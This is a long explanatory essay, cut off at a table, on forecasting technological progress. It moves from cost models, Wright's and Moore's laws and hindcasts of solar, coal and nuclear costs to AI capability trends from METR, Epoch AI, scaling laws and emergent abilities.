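A forecast for one component is almost useless. After 99 attempts its expected cost is 0.01, but the standard deviation is about the same, and the middle 95% of outcomes run from about 0.0003 to 0.037, more than a hundredfold difference.

Suppose the product has 100 such components and engineers make 99 attempts on each, with luck on one having no effect on the others. The expected total cost falls from 100 to 1. Some components will do much better than average and others much worse, but these differences largely cancel, as they do over many coin tosses. The standard deviation of the total grows in proportion to √*n*, where *n* is the number of components, while the expected total grows in proportion to *n*. The standard deviation is therefore about 1/√*n* of the expected total, or 10% for 100 components. Nobody can say in advance which of the 9,900 attempts will succeed,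 but the total cost will end up between 0.8 and 1.2 about 95 times in 100.

This works only if the cost is spread fairly evenly. If one component makes up half the total and a hundred others share the rest equally, the total fluctuates by

√(0.5² + 100 × 0.005²) ≈ 0.50

or about 50% of its expected value. A product with only four equal components would be just as predictable. The number of parts in a technology therefore says little about how steadily it will improve.

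### Components that affect one another

Changing one part of a machine often means changing others, as when a new engine needs a different gearbox. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended Muth's model to cover this. In their version, each attempt has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component whose cost depends on it. There are *d* of these, including the component itself.
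3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them all.

Improvement is slower when *d* is larger, because a good draw for one component can come with a bad draw for another. Suppose the affected components currently cost 0.1 in total. With one component, a new draw has a 1 in 10 chance of being cheaper. With two, the chance of a lower total is 1 in 200, and with three it is 1 in 6,000.

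McNerney and colleagues showed that in the long run the total cost falls in proportion to

*t*^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ measures how hard it is to find cheap versions of a single component and equals 1 when all costs are equally likely, as in the simple case above. Halving the cost then takes 2^(γ*d*) times as many attempts. If γ*d* is 1, that means twice as many, and if γ*d* is 3 it means eight times as many. When γ*d* is 3, each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by about 20%, which is a common figure in records of real manufacturing. The total number of components makes no difference to this long-run rate, although a product with more components takes longer to reach it.

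In real products, components differ in how many others they are tied to. Engineers can improve a component by starting from it or from any other component that affects it, so the easiest of these starting points determines how fast it improves. A component becomes a bottleneck when even its easiest starting point is hard. As the other components get cheaper, the bottleneck makes up a growing share of the total cost, and eventually its rate of improvement determines how fast the whole product improves.

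McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components were equally slow to improve, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, a single component was much slower than the rest, so the total cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly on the rare occasions when an attempt to improve that component succeeded. Two runs of this design could have very different costs after the same number of attempts. The average over thousands of runs still followed the formula, but a forecaster has only one history to predict, and when one component is the bottleneck, that history depends largely on chance.

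### What the model leaves out

The engineers in this model learn nothing from experience except which version is currently cheapest. McNerney and colleagues point out that an intelligent designer who knew some science and had studied earlier designs should do better. The model also keeps the connections between components fixed, whereas real engineers often make progress by rearranging them. Both simplifications probably make the model underestimate progress.

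Another simplification makes the model too optimistic by letting costs fall arbitrarily close to zero, given enough attempts. Real products often need materials or energy that do not get cheaper. If these account for a fifth of the original cost, searching for better parts cannot reduce the total below that fifth. Muth's theory allows cost reductions to stop eventually, since a fixed set of possibilities includes a best one.

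The model also predicts that technologies with more entangled designs improve more slowly. Engineers already chart which parts of a design affect which, so someone could test this by comparing those charts with the technologies' cost records. McNerney and colleagues proposed this test but did not carry it out, and they warned that γ would be hard to measure separately. Their work shows that blind trial and error could produce the kind of trend seen in real cost records, but not that it did.

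### From attempts to years

Using this model to forecast costs by year requires knowing how many attempts are made each year. Suppose a company makes ten attempts a year on a single component. The expected cost is 1/101 after ten years and 1/201 after twenty, so the first decade cuts the cost about a hundredfold and the second only halves it. To halve the cost every year, the company would have to double its total number of attempts every year. The computer chip industry likewise needed ever more research to keep improving chips at the same pace.

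Two rules of thumb describe how real costs fall. *Wright's law* is that the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time *cumulative production*, the number of units ever made, doubles. It comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane costs by the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. *Moore's law* was originally the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In its general form, it is the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year.

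Under Wright's law, costs fall as people make more of a product, while under Moore's law they fall with time alone. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws agree whenever cumulative production grows at a constant rate. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, a steady decline that also fits Moore's law.

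Wright's own evidence was narrower than the law named after him. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, not new designs. Ford's Model T is a similar example, and its cost followed Wright's law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). Predicting a kind of technology requires knowing whether trends also continue when designs change, so records of transistors or DNA sequencing, whose designs changed radically, are more relevant.

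Steady growth can also come from combining old ideas. Ten ingredients can be combined in 1,024 ways (2^10), and twenty in more than a million. Jones (2022) showed that when the number of random draws grows this fast, economic growth can be exponential even if exceptionally good ideas are very rare. The best of a huge number of draws is then only slightly better than the best of a large number, but the number of combinations grows fast enough to make up for it. So a steady trend does not depend on the particular search that Muth described.

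### Tests on past technologies

Researchers use *hindcasting* to test whether such trends can predict anything. They pick a past date, fit a formula to the data available by then, forecast the years that followed, and compare the forecast with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) applies this method to 62 technologies, ranging from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data each.

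The researchers tried six formulas. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production, rather than total production to date, did worse over short periods. The formula that combined Wright's law with Moore's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison, which shows that a close fit to past data doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

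Sahal's explanation accounts for the near tie between the laws, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Errors also grew with the length of the forecast. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 25 times the bottom for 2030.

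### Why errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors should grow. They assumed that the cost of each technology follows a *random walk with drift*:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + usual yearly change + random shock

Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. In this formula, shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, a forecaster using a straight trend line expects the price to return to that line. Under the random walk, the price starts falling again at the usual rate from its new, higher level.

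For a forecast τ years ahead, based on a record of *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error in the log cost is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ in the brackets is there because new shocks accumulate. The τ²/*m* is there because the forecaster has only a limited record from which to estimate the usual yearly change, and any mistake in that estimate adds up year after year.

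The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For a forecast twenty years ahead, a record of twenty yearly changes makes the sum in the brackets 20 + 20 = 40. With only five yearly changes, the sum is 20 + 80 = 100, and most of the error comes from misjudging the trend.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only the latest five yearly changes, which allowed them to make 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, probably because a shock in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. When Farmer and Lafond added this persistence to their model, it matched the errors well. Longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that the underlying trends were fairly stable.

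Some trends changed abruptly, in what economists call *structural breaks*. The cost of DNA sequencing, for example, began to fall much faster around 2008, when laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but the errors they measured include the effects of breaks in their data. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

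A real forecaster would probably do worse. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole records. But a forecaster partway through a record cannot see the rest of it, and a technology about to stall might look just like one that will keep improving. Farmer and Lafond also chose the strength of the persistence to match the errors. It is more than twice as large as direct estimates from the individual technologies, so it may be making up for something else the model lacks. Forecasts for more than eleven years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic. Of the 53 technologies that remained, they classify 39 as chemicals, a group that includes plastics and metals, and none is software.

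### An error band for solar panels

Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. In Farmer and Lafond's data their log price had fallen by about 0.10 a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.15, over 33 yearly changes. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead. The central estimate is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

The formula gives the error in the log price a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.58, or a standard deviation of 0.76. About 95% of outcomes should fall within two standard deviations of the forecast. That means dividing or multiplying the forecast price by 4.6, which gives a range of about 3 to 69 cents.

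Allowing for persistent shocks makes the expected squared error about 1.8 times as large. The band then runs from about 2 cents to $1.18, and the chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 rises from about 1% to 5%. So even a decades-long trend supports only a loose forecast of the price 17 years ahead, although it gives good reason to expect a large fall.

A loose forecast can still be useful for comparing technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 but whose price had no trend. They could estimate, without knowing how future panels would work, that the two prices would meet after about eleven years, in 2024, if solar's price kept falling at its usual rate.

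Technologies whose costs fall faster usually have wider error bands. Among the 53 technologies, those whose log cost fell by 0.10 a year typically had yearly shocks of about 0.10, while those whose log cost fell by 0.50 a year had shocks of about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond could not explain this pattern, but it means that using the narrow error bands of a slowly improving technology, such as milk production, to forecast a fast one would understate the uncertainty.

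### Coal, nuclear power and solar

Someone in the late 1950s who expected both nuclear and solar power to get cheaper, because they believed technologies generally do, would have been right only about solar. The first commercial nuclear plant had opened in 1956, and a satellite launched in 1958 carried solar cells. Farmer and Lafond report that, after inflation, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants rose two- or threefold. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

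The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, but after inflation it costs roughly what it did in 1890. Miners have found better methods in that time, but they have also used up many of the seams easiest to reach, which may have cancelled out the gains.

Coal power also shows how a bottleneck limits progress. Fuel is about 40% of the cost of electricity from a coal plant. Unless coal gets cheaper or plants burn it more efficiently, the electricity will still cost about 40% of what it does now even if everything else becomes free. Typical plants turn only about a third of coal's energy into electricity, but even doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel cost, while the cost of solar panels halves in about seven years.

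The contrast with nuclear power is harder to interpret. Part of the rise in its cost paid for safer plants, so a unit of nuclear electricity in 1980 was in some ways a different product from a unit in 1960. Solar companies also make millions of nearly identical panels and can try out changes cheaply, while each nuclear plant takes years to build. On Muth's account, a technology that engineers have fewer chances to experiment with should improve more slowly, but that alone would not make costs rise. To distinguish these three cases in advance, forecasters needed a record of how each one's cost was changing, because a general belief in technological progress would not have separated them.

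### Later tests

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise for Wright's law with 51 products and technologies. They derived an error formula and found that it worked reasonably well. They also showed that if production grows at a constant rate, the expected errors are exactly the same for Wright's law as for Moore's. Researchers would need more technologies whose production had risen and fallen sharply to tell the two laws apart, and such cases are rare in the data.

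Their test was much easier than real forecasting because they supplied the formula with the amount that companies went on to produce, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. It is also unclear how far production causes costs to fall, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. A government can make solar panels cheaper by ordering more of them only if costs fall mainly because of production rather than the passage of time.

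*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking and ends with work still to do. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) have since done some of that work in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, which studies how widely people use a technology instead of how much it costs. Use usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. In hindcasts for 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, their central forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread.

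That is an impressive result, but all 120 technologies were mature, so they had already succeeded. The test therefore shows how well people can predict the growth of a technology that will eventually spread, but not how well they can predict whether a new one will spread at all. Growth forecasts can also still be very uncertain. Wagenvoort and colleagues' 90% range for world power generation in 2050 spans a factor of sixteen for solar and about four for wind.

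Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that people often fit diffusion curves too confidently when a technology is young. He treats S-curves as regularities in the data, not laws that a technology must follow. He writes that careless use of them can turn contested political processes into "stories of inevitability".

### When a trend deserves trust

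The model and the tests suggest that before extending a trend, a forecaster should check above all whether any single part of the technology already accounts for most of the cost, or soon will. A smooth record doesn't rule this out, because the trend may have been smooth only while other parts were still expensive enough to be worth improving. Coal-fired electricity got cheaper while plants were improving, but the price of coal limits how much cheaper it can get.

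A forecaster should also look for anything that could affect all the components at once, because their random variations cancel out only if they are mostly independent. If every pair of components has a correlation of 0.25 (where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they move exactly together), the total will fluctuate by at least half its expected value, however many components there are. A technology with hundreds of components may therefore be much less predictable than it looks if they all come from one supplier.

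The trend also depends on continued funding for the search. Suppose the total number of attempts made so far has been doubling every year, and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. If the yearly number of attempts then stops growing, the next 20% cut will take two years, the one after that four, and the one after that eight. Because costs will still be falling, a forecaster who watches only the cost may take a while to notice that the trend has broken.

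The thing measured also has to stay the same. Television sets improved so much in quality that their price alone understates the progress, while nuclear plants became safer as they became more expensive. People who choose their own measure can also pick one that happens to have moved smoothly. A trend that continued after somebody named it is much better evidence than one found afterwards by looking through many records.

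A forecast should not look much further ahead than the record goes back, and it should include an error band that has proved accurate for other technologies. Six years of data can support a cautious forecast for the next year or two, but not a precise date twenty years away, however straight the trend line looks. AI depends on chips, data, research and money, and only AI's own record can show whether one of these has become a bottleneck.

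## AI trends that continued while the methods changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, and within about a year the other leading laboratories were training their best models in much the same way. Measures of AI ability from METR and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cover the years before and after this change, so they show what happened to the trends.

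This natural experiment is imperfect because laboratories were also spending more every year, and because the new method works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, which are also the kind most benchmarks use.

### From larger models to longer reasoning

Before o1, laboratories improved their models mainly by pretraining larger networks on more text. They then relied much more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check an answer or run the code. The resulting models reason at length, so they also use more computing power on each answer.

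Every reasoning model still starts as a pretrained language model, but the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years before succeeding around March 2026. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If gw is right, reinforcement learning kept OpenAI's models improving while pretraining, the older source of progress, contributed little.

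### How METR measures time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation estimates it using self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of success. It pays skilled people to do most of these tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. One task, described on the blog emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

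The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's horizon is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

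The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The model's success rate at that length, about 50%, is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

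### The seven-month trend after March 2025

METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), published that March. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Twenty months later, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. Starting from one hour, twenty months of growth should give:

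- 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours, if the horizon doubles every seven months
- 2^(20/4) = 32 hours, if it doubles every four months
- 2^(20/3.6) ≈ 47 hours, if it doubles every 3.6 months

Growth from 1 hour to 27 hours in that time means a doubling about every 4.2 months. This is slower than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report, but their figure describes a trend across many models, while the 4.2 is calculated from two measurements that METR made with different tasks.

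METR had to change the tasks because models were completing nearly all the old ones. Its February 2026 progress report noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by May METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that the human times for the new set are mostly estimates, not measurements.

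The choice of tasks can greatly affect the estimated doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models had not changed. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed near 196 days.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the 27-hour horizon were off by that much and the starting horizon of one hour were right, the true figure would be between about 12 and 62 hours, and the doubling time between about 5.6 and 3.4 months. The seven-month trend would still hold only if the new tasks exaggerated the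 horizon almost fourfold. The trend therefore very probably sped up, though the exact amount is unknown.

Growth in AI time horizons sped up gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Greenblatt had thought that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by that August, but the scale-up happened without a very large jump in horizons.

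Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may be an illusion. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range between early 2023 and late 2024. All the growth since March 2025 has been beyond it, so that growth is more impressive than equally fast growth would have been in 2024.

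A forecast from January 2026 shows how hard it is to judge the rate even with all this data. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, started from a five-hour horizon, extended the long-run trend to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised that to 24 in case growth had sped up. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this much too conservative because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached an estimated 12 hours. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December, a fourfold increase based on one noisy measurement with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, though the new tasks may be harder than the old ones, which would explain some of the miss.

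### Epoch AI's combined scale

Single benchmarks are poor for following a long trend because the early models all fail them and the later ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single level of capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

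where *α* is larger for benchmarks whose questions are of similar difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then found the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they took.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with an *α* of 2, a model that starts at 50% and improves at that rate will score 75% after one year, 90% after two and 96% after three. Someone watching only that benchmark would think progress was slowing, even though the model gained the same number of units each year.

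Ho and colleagues also tested what a forecaster could have predicted in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. A straight line fitted to the earlier data slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, so the old trend gave a fairly good forecast even though the data behind it included almost no models of that kind.

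A computer search for a bend in the trend line found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method still detected an acceleration, on average, in 38% of simulations that had none. The bend also comes several months before the reasoning model o1 was released. Either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress.

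Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's progress on that index had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3. This second change in the rate of progress came a year after the first reasoning models, and METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research. So the rate has probably changed twice in under three years, and only the first change came at about the time of the new method.

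### A few large inventions or many small ones

AI progress should follow a steady trend if it comes from many small, independent inventions, because their successes and failures should average out. If it comes from a few large inventions, a steady trend is more surprising and gives less reason to expect the trend to continue.

Ho and colleagues measured how much inventions contribute overall. They described each model's capability as

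*C* = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of its design and training methods. To find *k*, they used three families of LLaMA models from Meta, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 every year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The three families disagree so much, though, that the true factor could be anywhere from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

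*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines how much individual inventions contributed to gains in training efficiency. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from small models to measure how much computing each one saved. Together, these improvements explained less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature explained less than another tenfold.

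Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. The team compared the two and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. When they extrapolated this to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from this change.

That extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes they trained, and the accounting may miss better training data and techniques that companies kept secret. But it shows how a smooth curve can come from very few inventions. If a new design's advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a thousandfold increase will raise the measured efficiency of the field's algorithms eightfold, even if nobody invents anything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this kind of effect doesn't occur, because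 they lacked the data to test for it.

Progress in image recognition seems to have come mostly from many small improvements, as Genewein and colleagues report, but the pattern may differ between fields. For language models, the smooth trend doesn't prove that many independent inventions sustain it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning looks like another large invention. It changed the slope of the trend instead of causing a sudden jump, partly because laboratories applied it on a larger scale with each new model.

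### How much of the trend money bought

Some sceptics say these curves mainly show rising investment. The figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough check. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year and better methods supply 0.30, more compute must supply the remaining 0.25. With *k* at 0.168, that requires training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the actual growth rate for leading models.

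On these numbers, if compute stopped growing, progress would continue at a little over half its old speed. Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting their scale into time horizons. By that formula, the horizon would then double about every seven and a half months instead of every four. They estimate that better methods contribute 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute could supply anywhere from about a tenth to four-fifths of the progress.

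The real slowdown would probably be worse than this division suggests, because both terms depend partly on money. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and if Gundlach's team is right, some of the gains that seem to come from better methods appear only as models grow.

The trend is therefore conditional, but still useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, argues that trends in compute and investment are informative about the future because they reflect hardware costs and decisions by people with money at stake. Chip orders and construction plans are also visible years ahead. But investors also watch capability trends. Good results attract the money that pays for further progress, so one disappointing year could slow both investment and progress.

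### Whether the measures were chosen to fit

METR published its trend in March 2025, six months after o1, and Ho and colleagues published theirs that December, so neither forecast was on record before the method changed. The test from September 2024 uses a scale built with hindsight, partly from benchmarks that did not yet exist, although its makers chose that date to make the test harder. The twenty months since March 2025 are better evidence, because METR had already named its trend and could not choose the results that followed. But that period only tests whether the trend continued while laboratories expanded the new method, which is an easier test than whether it continued through the switch to that method.

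The larger worry is that the new method and the measures favour the same abilities. In November 2026 METR added tasks that depend on judgement, including designing tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are still too few such tasks to fit a trend to them.

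AI's performance on ordinary work may also lag behind its performance on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon for this work at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The comparison is rough, since employees may ask for things that no one could do, and METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would imply. This covers only four months at one company, but if the pattern continues,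 progress on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how quickly AI takes on real work.

### Direction and rate

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from a one-hour horizon to two is as large an improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. Fithian's easy stretch is an example. A curve that accelerates on one reasonable scale can therefore be a straight line on another.

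The choice of scale affects the measured rate of progress much more than its direction. Stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change which of two models is better, so if later models complete tasks that earlier ones could not, progress has continued on any scale. Nor does it change the date on which a model first completed half of a given set of tasks. Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by predicting such dates, though they still have to choose a scale when they extend a trend to make the prediction.

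By this test the direction was predictable, at least for tasks with checkable answers. The best models kept improving when the method changed, with no pause in METR's record or Epoch AI's. But this was only one change. METR's record begins in 2019 with models that were already transformers, so it can't show whether the trend held through the earlier switch to transformers.

The rate of progress was only roughly predictable. Someone who extended METR's trend of doubling every seven months from March 2025 would have expected a 27-hour horizon in about December 2027, thirteen months too late. Epoch AI's trend line was more accurate over a single year, but its slope appears to have doubled in 2024 and then increased again.

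Errors of this size matter more as forecasts get longer. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would reach about 200 hours (five working weeks) after another twenty months at the old rate, but nearly 1,300 hours (more than seven months of full-time work) if it doubled every 3.6 months. Cotra doubts that such long horizons would mean much, because people usually divide projects of that length into shorter tasks, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred very short tests. If models can do each part and keep track of the whole, they might complete a year-long project well before their measured horizon reaches a year.

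## What the trends do not predict about particular systems

Time horizons and combined benchmark scores average over many tasks. The most accurate forecasts in AI are of an even broader average, a model's error in predicting ordinary text, and we can infer surprisingly little from them about any particular ability the model will have.

### Forecasting average error

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on each token in a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, and 5% gives a loss of about 3. A model's average error is its average loss over a large body of text.

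A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. A well-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little text. If α is a third, for example, a developer needs eight times as many parameters to halve the second term. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, reports that the original team trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should double the text whenever they double the model's size.

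OpenAI used a simpler law to forecast the loss of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the company trained small models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where *C* is training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes. If *b* were −0.1, ten thousand times as much compute would remove about 60% of the rest. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any of that run's results, and the final loss matched it closely. This is a remarkably long extrapolation, but it covers a single design that OpenAI had already chosen.

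OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. Researchers can't measure a trend on the hardest problems because small models rarely solve them, so the method is least useful for predicting new abilities.

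Larger models had been doing worse on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when a good bet has lost or a bad one has won. GPT-4 broke this trend and did far better. Its exam gains over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were uneven. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth and GPT-4 in the top tenth, yet both got 2 out of 5 in English literature. On two similar school mathematics contests, GPT-4 doubled GPT-3.5's score on one and scored slightly lower on the other.

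### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described how a model's average performance can be predictable even when its performance on a particular task is not. They compared this to weather, in which seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average moves smoothly.

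Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem. If the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1, its probability of giving the right answer rises from 5% to 90%. Its average loss over all tokens falls by only 2.9/100,000, or about 0.00003, which is too little to notice on a graph.

One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that people can ask a model almost anything, so some abilities stay unknown until someone tries them. Trend lines can't cover those abilities because nobody has thought to measure them. For example, a video game company adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found ways to make it discuss any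 subject.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

### How harsh scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*^*n*. The table shows this chance for a 20-step task if each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

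| Steps correct | Average number correct out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
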